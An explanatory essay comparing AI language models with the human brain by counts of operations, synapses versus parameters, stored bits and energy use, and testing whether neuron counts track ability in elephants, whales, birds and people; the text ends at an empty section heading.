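# Comparing AI systems with the human brain in fixed units, and what the comparison says about human-level AI

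## What can be counted in a brain and in an AI system?

Comparing an artificial intelligence (AI) system with the human brain in fixed units means counting the same thing in both, such as operations per second, connections, stored bits or the number of words each has learned from. Since the early days of computing, researchers have used such counts to judge how close machines are to human ability and to forecast when they would reach it. Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, reported estimates of the brain's storage ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits (bits) and thought the lower values more likely. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to pass for a person in written conversation. The mathematician John von Neumann, in work published in 1958, assumed 14 bits a second for each of 10¹⁰ nerve cells. Over sixty years, if nothing is forgotten,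 that adds up to 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, about 280,000 times the highest estimate Turing reported.

### The parts on each side

A human brain has about 86 billion signalling cells, called neurons. A neuron can fire a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre, the axon, to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There, the spike can trigger the release of a chemical that shifts the receiving neuron's electrical state. If enough of these shifts push that neuron past a threshold, it fires too. The expected size of the shift is the synapse's weight, which changes with past activity on both sides of the synapse, so experience leaves a trace there. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives this outline and then lists signals that the outline omits and a count of synapses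 would miss: chemicals that drift among many cells at once, direct electrical contacts between neurons, and possibly signals involving non-neuronal cells called glia.

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, is a very large set of numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. To produce each new token, it puts the text so far through many rounds of multiplication and addition with the parameters. Training sets the parameters. In its main stage, the developer's computers run the model over an enormous body of text, compare its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Inference is the use of the finished model, with the parameters fixed. The brain does not have these separate phases. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) observes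 in *More than MACs* that it can take in new information and apply it immediately.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. Moonshot AI, for instance, built a model with 896 "expert" blocks that uses 16 at a time. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion.

The unit of computing work is the FLOP (floating point operation), one arithmetic operation on two numbers. Totals are given in FLOP, and rates are given in FLOP/s, the number of operations a machine does each second. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition model that takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as many. A chip running continuously at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would classify the picture in 10¹⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10⁻⁴ seconds and train the model in 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours.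 A brain's FLOP/s can't be compared directly with a model's training FLOP, because the first is a rate and the second is a total.

### Four quantities that people confuse

Writers on the subject often confuse how fast a system works, how much it stores, how much data it has learned from, and how much energy it uses. A large value of one implies very little about the others. For example, a small model can run very fast, and a large model can have been trained on little text.

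DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, is a convenient example because the company published most of the figures. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

Each active parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the usual rule of thumb of 2 FLOP per active parameter, or about 10¹¹ FLOP per token for V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports a measured speed of 88.6 tokens a second for a single user on a smaller model in the same series. If V4-Pro ran at that speed (an assumption, since a larger model needs more hardware to keep up), it would perform about 10¹³ FLOP/s. This estimate is low because the rule leaves out the work of consulting earlier text,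 which grows with the length of the text and can become most of the total. The FLOP is also not a fully uniform unit. Arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers can take fewer resources than arithmetic on long ones, and DeepSeek's engineers convert to "equivalent" 8-bit operations when they compare models.

An estimate of V4-Pro's power use can start from its size in memory. The company stores the expert parameters, which make up most of the model, in 4 bits each, so the whole model takes at least 0.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws hundreds of watts. Holding V4-Pro in memory therefore takes at least ten H100s, which together draw several thousand watts.

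On the human side, the range for operations per second is Carlsmith's estimate of what would be enough to do the brain's work; nobody has measured the brain in FLOP/s. The other figures come from *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), an essay by a mathematician who calls his own comparison crude and gives no source for the number of words a person encounters. These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

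| Quantity | Human brain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s thought to be enough | about 10¹³ FLOP/s, one conversation | brain, by 1 to 10,000 times |
| Connections | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses | 1.6 × 10¹² parameters | brain, by about 60 to 600 times |
| Language learned from | 10⁸–10⁹ words by adulthood | 3.3 × 10¹³ tokens | model, by some 10,000 to 100,000 times |
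| Power while running | about 20 watts | several thousand watts | model, by a few hundred times |

The model has far fewer connections than the brain but has gone through vastly more words, so which one comes out ahead depends largely on the unit chosen. It is also unclear whether the third row favors the model. A model that has gone through ten thousand lifetimes of language has encountered a great many facts that no single person has, but needing that much language looks like a weakness in a learner.

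Smaller choices of unit also matter, but less. Counting only active parameters raises the brain's lead in connections to between 2,000 and 20,000 times. Counting bits changes little. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse to put the brain at 59 to 590 terabytes, about 70 to 700 times the size of V4-Pro. (Whether a synapse and a parameter are the same sort of thing is a separate question.) Developers also divide text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion of its developer's own tokens, and the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens in any of the rival schemes the developer tested. A difference of about 20 per cent is negligible in a ratio of ten thousand, but it would matter a good deal in a comparison of two models.

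The power row is the least stable of the four because the result depends on what one divides by. The brain draws far fewer watts in total, but the twelve language models that Olin-Ammentorp compared with it used less energy per word. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules a word. The figures for the models, which ran on current chips, come from public measurements and assume two tokens per word. Per elementary operation, the brain is more efficient in most cases. He estimates that it performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second for each watt, and most of the 170 AI chips in the survey he used fall below the lower figure.

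The models' good showing per word also has a condition attached. A chip spends much of its energy moving parameters out of memory, and it can share that cost among several requests if it handles them together, a practice known as batching. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

E(b) ≈ (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k the fixed cost of moving the parameters, and m the extra cost of each request. With a single request, every token bears the whole of k. With many, the cost falls towards m. The brain gets its 6 joules a word with a batch of one.

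### What is one system?

Batching also makes the phrase "a single AI system" ambiguous. The table describes one conversation with one model. The machine that generated 88.6 tokens a second for one user generated 1,327 in total for 64 simultaneous users, or about 21 each, so it performed fifteen times as many operations per second with the same stored parameters. One running copy of a model can carry on 64 conversations, and we can choose to call that one system or 64. The choice changes the operations per second in the table's first row by an order of magnitude but doesn't affect the parameter count in the second.

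A second meaning of "AI system" is the model together with its tools and software, such as a search engine, a place to run programs, and files for notes. The number of parameters then no longer measures what the system can store or look up. The fair comparison is with a person who has a library and a computer, and the number of synapses doesn't measure what that person can look up either. Carlsmith considers only the brain's part in a task when the task also needs a body or information processing somewhere else.

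The third is many copies working together. Operations and watts grow with the number of copies, but the amount of training text stays the same because every copy starts from the same parameters. The natural comparison seems to be with a company or a profession.

The comparison also has to specify a human standard. Carlsmith's target is a generic human brain. People who ask whether a model has reached human level often have a higher standard in mind, something like one machine that matches the best physicist, the best novelist and the best person in every other field.

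### What a count might prove

Even if the numbers were exact and everyone agreed on the system, someone might want to draw any of four different conclusions. Broadly, each needs more premises than the one before.

The least demanding claim is that two systems are equal in the quantity counted. It requires only a unit that means the same thing for both, and it implies nothing about ability. People usually want more, and speak of the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain. Carlsmith doubts that this phrase has one definite meaning. If someone asked how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, the question would have no answer until they explained what they wanted to know, even though bricks can make a bridge. Someone asking about the brain might likewise want the FLOP/s needed to perform its tasks by any method, by a method that resembles the brain's, or by one that engineers could realistically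 find. These numbers could be very different.

A claim that some amount is sufficient is clearer. If the old bridge is brick, one can count the bricks and conclude that, say, 100,000 are enough for a bridge like that. Carlsmith similarly asks how many FLOP/s are enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform. To answer from the brain, one has to assume that the count captures whatever in the brain matters for the tasks, that the computer has enough memory and fast enough internal communication to keep its arithmetic units busy, and that it has the right software, which may be very hard to create. Under those assumptions, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10²¹ is needed.

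Counting the brain's resources doesn't establish how much a task requires, because another method might need less. The brain may use far more than a given task needs. Turing thought so about storage, and his figure of 10⁹ bits for a conversation is below even the smallest estimate he quoted for the brain. However, Carlsmith reports the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If that is right, a count of the brain's resources is close to the minimum for those tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

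Forecasting a date for human-level AI takes the most premises. "By 2040" rests on a claim that some amount of computation is sufficient, and "not before 2040" on a claim that some amount is necessary, so a forecast with both limits has the difficulties of both claims. It also needs premises about the future price of computing, how much someone will pay for it, how much computation and data training will take, and how long people will need to find methods that work. Training has to be estimated separately because running a system may take a billion times less computation than training it, as the image model shows. Carlsmith's comparison with the hardware of 2020 shows how much these extra premises matter. A chip that did about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s then cost around $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached about 4 × 10¹⁷. Machines inside and above his range already existed, yet he warned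 that AI as capable as the brain need not follow soon. Turing, too, expected the hardware to be adequate and thought the problem was mainly programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily at that rate might finish the job in fifty years. As a faster way, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and teaching it.

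## Can a model's parameters be counted against a brain's synapses?

The simplest argument that AI systems are still too small is a count of connections. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a large language model has about 10¹² parameters. Both seem to store what has been learned. If one synapse corresponds to one parameter, today's models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than a brain.

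Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a current version of this reasoning in *Physical Foundation Models*. They propose building a finished model permanently into hardware, for example a block of glass whose fine structure steers light so that the light carries out the model's arithmetic. Such hardware might hold 10¹⁵ parameters or more, and one reason they give for wanting a model that large is what they call the "biology counting argument". The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and its neurons behave in much more complex ways than the units of an artificial network, so human-level intelligence may require 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. That would be 10, 10,000 or 10 million parameters per synapse. Wright and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and don't claim to know whether future AI will need models of this size.

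The argument is stronger than it may look. Someone who thinks 10¹² parameters are enough has to explain what the other 99 per cent of the synapses do. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would probably have favoured people who managed with a hundredth of the connections, if that had been possible. But a correct synapse count isn't enough to show that more parameters are necessary. Each synapse must also be equivalent to at least about one parameter, and human ability must depend on most of the brain's synapses.

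### How researchers count synapses

Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain. In *Stereology of neuronal connections*, Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003) estimated the number in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, from five men who had died at an average age of about 22. They cut one hemisphere of each brain into slices, laid a grid of points over them, and estimated the volume of the neocortex from the number of points that fell on it. They then took small blocks of tissue at random, cut them into sections less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, and photographed neighbouring sections under an electron microscope. They counted a synapse only if it appeared in one section and not in the next. Large synapses run through more sections than small ones, but each synapse ends only once, so its size doesn't affect its chance of being counted. These counts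 gave the density of synapses, which they multiplied by the volume of the neocortex to estimate the total.

Tang and colleagues' five totals ranged from 130 to 193 trillion synapses, with a mean of 165 trillion. They counted an average of 288 synapses in each hemisphere, so each one counted represents nearly 600 billion in the final figure. They also corrected for the tissue shrinking by 22 per cent during preparation.

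Other work gives quite different densities. Tang and colleagues found about 280 million synapses per cubic millimetre. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) reconstructed one cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex and found 150 million. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* (2025) reports 410 million in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory, and cites 490 million for part of another area, measured the same way. A computer simulation, *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024), assumes 660 million throughout. Tang and colleagues measured an average neocortex volume of 590 cubic centimetres. At that volume, the lowest of these densities would give about 90 trillion synapses and the highest about 390 trillion. Density varies from place to place, so neither total can be treated as a measurement, but the synapse count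 for the neocortex alone seems uncertain by a factor of about four.

Estimates for the whole brain are less reliable than those for the neocortex. The research group AI Impacts found a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses on a website that gave no citation or explanation, and itself settled on about 10¹⁴. A common shortcut is to multiply the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron. With 86 billion neurons and the 6,940 synapses per neuron that Tang and colleagues report, this gives 600 trillion. That total is probably far too high, because their average is for the neocortex and only about 16 billion neurons are in the cortex. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, where the great majority are tiny cells that receive only a handful of connections each.

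*On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects published estimates of the number of neurons in the human brain, which range from 30 to 138 billion, and of the number of synapses per neuron, which range from 1,000 to 30,000. Nowinski multiplies the two and halves the product because each synapse belongs to two neurons, which gives between 15 trillion and 2,000 trillion synapses. Most of that spread comes from the estimates of synapses per neuron.

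The familiar figure of 86 billion neurons is also in doubt. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains, whose counts he reconstructed as 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. He calculated that such a small sample shows only that the average probably lies between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study he found used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and put the average between 61 and 73 billion. He found no clear explanation for the difference. Roberto Lent, whose group did the second study, has since defended the usual number and answered the criticism about sample size in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).

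This dispute matters little for the comparison with AI. The two ends of Goriely's range differ by a factor of 1.6, and Tang and colleagues did not use the number of neurons to get their total. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, also cites three studies of the cortex, and in each the person with the most neurons had at least twice as many as the person with the fewest. A twofold difference between a brain and a model would therefore mean very little, but the counting argument claims a hundredfold difference. An estimate of about 10¹⁴ synapses has reasonable support from the neocortex alone, while 10¹⁵ is an upper guess with much less evidence.

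### Which parameters to count

A model's parameter count is known exactly if its developer publishes it. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Mistral reports 1.05 trillion for Mistral Large 4, of which 49 billion are active for each token. V4-Pro also has 49 billion active parameters, so the two models do about the same amount of arithmetic with their parameters for each token, although V4-Pro has about 50% more parameters in total.

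The active parameter count measures the work per token, and the total measures the room for storing what the model has learned. The total is the better match for a count of synapses, because that count includes idle synapses too. Most synapses are idle at any given moment, since most neurons are not firing. The model also selects different blocks for different tokens, so over a long text it uses far more of its parameters than the active count suggests. The brain has 36 to 360 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has total parameters, and 95 to 950 times as many as Mistral Large 4 has.

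Wright and colleagues put today's largest networks at about 10¹² parameters and give GPT-5 and Gemini 3 as examples, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models. The figures in circulation are competitors' claims or guesses. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a more systematic way to guess, which is to test how many facts a closed model can recall and work out how many parameters it would need to store them. Such an estimate may be useful, but it assumes a rate of knowledge per parameter, so it can't also be evidence of that rate.

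### How much does each connection store?

One test of whether a synapse is equivalent to a parameter is how much information each can hold. The best-known estimate for the synapse comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. Larger synapses are stronger, so they measured synapse sizes in electron-microscope images of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, from three rats. To separate real differences in strength from noise, they looked for places where one axon connected twice to the same branch of the same neuron. The two synapses have had the same history of signals and should be equally strong, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength.

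In the 17 pairs they used, the typical variation was 8.3 per cent of the average size. Across all the synapses, the largest was about 60 times the size of the smallest. The number of distinguishable steps in that range is

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × z) ≈ 26

where z is about 1.02 and sets the steps far enough apart for an ideal observer to assign a synapse to the right one 69 per cent of the time. Since 2^4.7 is about 26, a synapse with 26 possible strengths can store 4.7 bits.

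Some later writers have confused the number of bits with the number of distinguishable states. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites Bartol and colleagues for "4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", but their figure was 4.7 bits. A synapse with 4.7 states would store only 2.2 bits.

The correct figure is also uncertain, because it comes from a few pairs of synapses in one region of the rat brain. Measurement errors would make the synapses look less precise than they are, so the true number of distinguishable strengths could be higher than 26. But a synapse carries the full 4.7 bits only if all 26 strengths are equally common, and they probably aren't. A single spike also carries very little information about the strength, because a synapse often releases no transmitter. For a synapse that responds to one spike in ten, Bartol and colleagues calculate that averaging the noise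 down to the observed precision takes about 1,300 spikes, which is about 22 minutes at one spike a second.

For language models, researchers can measure how much stored information can be recovered. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as "USA, capital, Washington D.C.", so that they could calculate how many bits of knowledge each model had stored. They found 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter took up 8 bits of memory. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, instead used random data, which has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. As they gave a model more data, the amount it memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. The rate varies between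 models and tests. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter from a similar experiment on another family of models.

The table uses 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, on the assumption that the rate still holds in models about a thousand times larger than the ones Morris and colleagues tested.

| System | Connections | Bits in each | Total storage |
|---|---|---|---|
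| Human neocortex, mean count | 1.65 × 10¹⁴ synapses | 4.7 | 97 terabytes |
| Whole brain, high guess | 10¹⁵ synapses | 4.7 | 590 terabytes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 × 10¹² parameters | 2 to 3.6 | 0.7 to 1.3 terabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 × 10¹² parameters | 2 to 3.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 terabytes |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 × 10¹² parameters | 2 to 3.6 | 0.3 to 0.5 terabytes |

By this measure, a synapse holds 1.3 to 2.4 times as much information as a parameter, so the brain's lead is still roughly a hundredfold or more.

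But the 4.7 bits are what someone with an electron microscope could read off a synapse, while the 2 to 3.6 bits are what a model gives back when prompted. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* draws this distinction for the brain. An ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach the upper limit on storage, but what matters for memory is how much the network can retrieve through its own spikes. The right comparison for the 4.7 bits is the memory that a parameter takes up, which is 4 bits for most of V4-Pro and 8 or 16 in many other models. For the 2 to 3.6 bits, it would be the amount a person can recall, divided by their number of synapses. Nobody has a good figure for that, and it could be far below 4.7.

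### What the sum leaves out

A synapse's strength doesn't capture everything the synapse does. Its effect also depends on timing, because a burst of spikes can temporarily strengthen or weaken it. The dendrite it sits on, one of the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, may combine signals in complicated ways before they reach the cell body. Neuromodulators, chemicals that drift among many cells, change how whole groups of synapses behave. This suggests that a synapse is worth more than one parameter, as Wright and colleagues suppose, but it doesn't show whether the factor is 2 or 10,000.

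The wiring may hold information too. In a language model, the designers fix which units are connected, and training changes only the strengths of the connections. A brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones, so which neurons are connected can store information. If an axon could connect to any of 1,000 neurons, its connection to one of them would hold about 10 bits, twice as much as the connection's strength. Nowinski calculates that a full list of which neuron connects to which would take 9 to 14 bytes per synapse, or 72 to 112 bits. But most of that is the space needed to write down addresses, and some of the wiring must come from how the brain grows rather than from learning.

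Counting the bytes in a map of brain tissue can greatly overstate the storage needed for its synaptic strengths. According to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, the cubic millimetre of cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues reconstructed takes 1.4 petabytes to encode. The strengths of its 150 million synapses, at 4.7 bits each, would fit in 88 megabytes.

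Other omissions favour the model. It uses the same parameters for every token, so what it has learned about a word is available wherever the word appears in the text. A synapse works only in its own location, so a brain needs separate connections to recognise the same shape in two parts of the visual field, and it can't copy learned connection strengths from one place to the other. Some of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses may therefore be duplicates that a model wouldn't need.

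A brain also sees, controls movement and regulates the body. If, for illustration, a tenth of the neocortex did everything that a language model does, the fair comparison would be with about 16 trillion synapses, only six times the number of parameters in Kimi K3. It is hard to say which parts of the brain to count, because reasoning in words draws on memory and perhaps also on the systems for vision and movement.

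### Hinton's opposite conclusion

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, draws the opposite conclusion from the same two counts. In interviews in 2023, he put the brain at 100 trillion connections and large language models at a trillion at most, but said that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. Taken literally, a hundred times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections means that the model stores 10,000 times as much per connection. Hinton concluded that the model's learning method may be better than the brain's. This method, backpropagation, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error.

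OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, so that part of the comparison was a guess, but the general point holds up well. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. No person knows all of Wikipedia, even though the brain has at least 14,000 times as many connections as that model has parameters.

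The main reply is that breadth of facts is only one part of ability. Fourteen billion bits is 1.75 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of even the low estimate of the brain's capacity, 59 terabytes. If an encyclopedia takes up so little room, a person's ignorance of most of it is almost no evidence of how much else the brain has stored. People know how to cross an icy street, what a friend's footsteps sound like and when an excuse is suspicious, and nobody has worked out how many bits any of that takes. Comparing only factual knowledge leaves out these abilities and so favours the system that has specialised in text.

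The model has also been trained on at least ten thousand times as much language as a person encounters, so its greater knowledge may come from having more data rather than from learning better. A person has far more connections and much less experience. An eighty-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a person has some 40,000 synapses for every second of it. Hinton himself had pointed out this surplus years earlier. Perhaps a learner with so little data does better if it spreads what it learns over many connections, even though that is an inefficient way to store facts. In that case, backpropagation may be better at storing what it learns from a huge amount of text in relatively few connections, while the brain may be better at learning from a few examples.

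This would also explain what the other 99 per cent of the synapses are for, and would weaken the biology counting argument. If the brain needs so many connections because it has so little data, a model with far more data could reach the same ability with fewer, at least for what people can learn from text.

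## Do larger counts go with greater ability, among animals and among AI models?

If a count measures ability, systems that we already know are more able should have higher counts. We can test this on both animals and AI models, because biologists have weighed brains and counted neurons in many species, and developers have trained models of many sizes.

No single test compares ability across all animals, so the correct ranking is clear only in coarse cases. Humans are more intelligent than any other species, in the usual sense of the word. Great apes are more flexible than monkeys, and crows outperform pigeons and chickens. A unit that ranks these animals in the wrong order does not measure ability, even if it ranks others correctly.

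### Elephants and the cerebellum

Brain mass is a poor guide to ability among animals. An African elephant's brain weighs about 4.6 kilograms, roughly three times as much as a person's. The traditional correction is the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. People then come first, with a value of 7 or 8. But Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) point out in *The elephant brain in numbers* that capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes on this measure, and that the elephant's 1.3 is about the same as a squirrel's.

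The researchers counted neurons instead, with a method called the isotropic fractionator. They cut a brain into pieces and ground each piece in detergent, which broke up the cells but left their nuclei whole. They stirred the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread, stained the DNA, counted the nuclei in a few tiny samples of known volume, and scaled the count up to the full volume. They used an antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons to find what fraction of the total were neurons. Because the liquid was uniform, it didn't matter that neurons had been packed more tightly in some parts of the brain than in others.

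The elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average of 86 billion, so the total number of neurons is as poor a guide to the two species' relative ability as brain mass is. However, 97.5 per cent of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for helping to control movement. Its cerebral cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the 16.3 billion in a human cortex.

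The human cerebellum, too, holds about four fifths of the brain's neurons. It also contributes to thinking, through circuits that connect it with the whole cortex, so there is no obvious reason to leave it out of the count. Leaving it out makes little difference to the ranking of most mammals, because they have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, but the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the elephant's extra neurons process information from the trunk, or the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate.

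That may well be right, but the group settled on the cortex alone only after counting the elephant's neurons. It had earlier proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum correlates best with cognitive ability, a measure that would put elephants far ahead of people. The choice of unit therefore depended partly on already knowing that elephants shouldn't rank above people.

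### How many neurons does a whale have?

Whales are the hardest case for the cortical count, because two counting methods give very different results. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. Using stereology, the microscope sampling method that Tang and colleagues used for human synapses, they estimated 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, almost twice the stereology estimate for people. They concluded that the number of neurons in the neocortex does not explain why people are more able than whales.

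Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, dispute such figures. An earlier team had used stereology to estimate 12.8 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale. With the isotropic fractionator, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found 3.2 billion. They also give a formula for predicting the cortical neurons of a whale or hoofed mammal from the mass of its brain:

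N = e^17.052 × M^0.6

where M is in grams. The pilot whales' brains weighed 3.6 kilograms on average, for which the formula gives about 3.5 billion neurons, less than a tenth of what Mortensen and colleagues reported.

They attribute the tenfold gap to the whale studies sampling too little tissue. The minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, from 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 sections, and Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 per whale. But small samples can't fully explain the gap, because the chance error in a count of 198 is about 7 per cent, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion neurons. One method or the other must also have a systematic error, for instance if the sampled spots were unusually dense.

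Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also argue that their method must work on whales because it roughly agrees with stereology on the number of glia and other non-neuronal cells, but this agreement could hold even if the antibody missed billions of neurons. If it had failed to mark 9.6 billion, the whole difference between the two minke counts, the method would have counted those neurons as non-neuronal cells. That would have raised the non-neuronal total of about 133 billion by only 7 per cent, too little to notice.

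The better argument for the lower count is that it is close to what the pattern in other non-primate mammals predicts for a cortex of that size, while the pilot whale figure requires neurons packed more than ten times as densely as expected. The lower count seems more likely to be right, but it comes from half of one brain of one species. If it is wrong, the number of cortical neurons fails as a guide to ability in whales, as the total number of neurons does in elephants.

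The same data show why brain mass is a poor guide. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues find that the mass of the cortex grows with the number of its neurons raised to the power 1.58 in non-primates and 1.09 in primates. A cortex with ten times the neurons is therefore about 38 times as heavy in a non-primate, but only 12 times as heavy in a primate. A cortex as heavy as the minke whale's would hold about 3.4 billion neurons under the non-primate rule and 36 billion under the primate rule.

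### Crows, parrots and ostriches

Birds pack neurons more tightly still. They have a region called the pallium, which corresponds to a mammal's cortex but isn't layered in the same way. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) counted neurons in 28 bird species for *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, and found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. For example, a macaw with a walnut-sized brain has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque with a lemon-sized brain, as Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) notes. *Bird brains*, a commentary on this work, suggests that flight favoured light brains with small, tightly packed neurons.

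Pallial neuron counts explain how such small brains can do so much, but they don't easily explain why crows make tools and plan ahead while ostriches are not known for anything remarkable. *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (Ströckens, Neves and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 300 million pallial neurons per hemisphere in two species of crow and in rooks, about 200 million in ostriches, and fewer than 100 million in pigeons and chickens. Only the rooks had significantly more than the ostriches.

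Before counting, Ströckens and colleagues proposed that the number of neurons in two "associative" parts of the pallium, which mostly don't receive signals directly from the senses, matters most for ability. Crows and rooks had about twice as many neurons there as the other birds. This is better evidence than a result from a unit chosen after the fact, though it comes from only six species, and two of the parts they examined were already thought to be large in birds that use tools.

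| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 kg | 37.2 billion (stereology), about 3.5 billion (predicted) |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 12.8 billion (stereology), 3.2 billion (fractionator) |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16.3 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.57 kg | 8 to 9 billion (estimated) |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | 6 to 7 billion |
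| Baboon | 0.15 kg | 2.9 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 0.09 kg | 1.7 billion |
| Ostrich | 16 g (forebrain only) | about 0.4 billion |
| Crows and rook | 5 g (forebrain only) | over 0.6 billion |

On these figures, the cortical neuron count still matches ability better than brain size does. If the low whale counts are correct, people have the most cortical neurons, followed by great apes and then monkeys, while three of the other species have heavier brains than people. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues call the number of pallial neurons the strongest anatomical correlate of cognitive ability across vertebrates. The advantage of neuron counts over brain size is less clear among birds alone. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which inventive behaviour went with the number of pallial neurons, but also with absolute and relative brain size.

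Brain mass is a weak predictor of ability, though, so outperforming it doesn't make neuron count a strong one. Olkowicz and colleagues write that crows and some parrots perform comparably to great apes on some cognitive tasks. A crow does this with about a tenth of a chimpanzee's neurons and fewer than half of a macaque's. Either those tasks need far fewer neurons than apes have, or each crow neuron contributes more to them than an ape neuron does.

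Neurons may not be equally capable across species. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite work showing that the minke whale's cortical neurons branch less than a giraffe's and have fewer spines, the small outgrowths that receive many of a neuron's synapses. The mix of neurons also differs. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 pallial neurons for every cerebellar neuron, compared with 0.26 in mammals, so total neuron counts aren't directly comparable between the two groups.

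### Brain size among people

People have the same kind of brain and can take the same tests. Nobody can count the neurons of a living person, so the large studies use brain volume from scans. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found that brain volume correlated with intelligence test scores at r = 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They also found signs that journals had favoured studies with stronger correlations. Nave and colleagues (2019) avoided that problem by registering their analysis in advance. Using scans and a short reasoning test from 13,608 British adults, they found r = 0.19.

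The relation is real but small. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in scores that goes with brain volume, about 4 to 6 per cent. If we picked two people at random and guessed that the one with the larger brain would score higher, we would be right about 56 to 58 per cent of the time (assuming both quantities follow a bell curve). Even among brains of the same kind, volume is a very poor guide to which person is more able. It may still be informative about large groups, or about differences much bigger than any found among people.

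### AI models trained by one method

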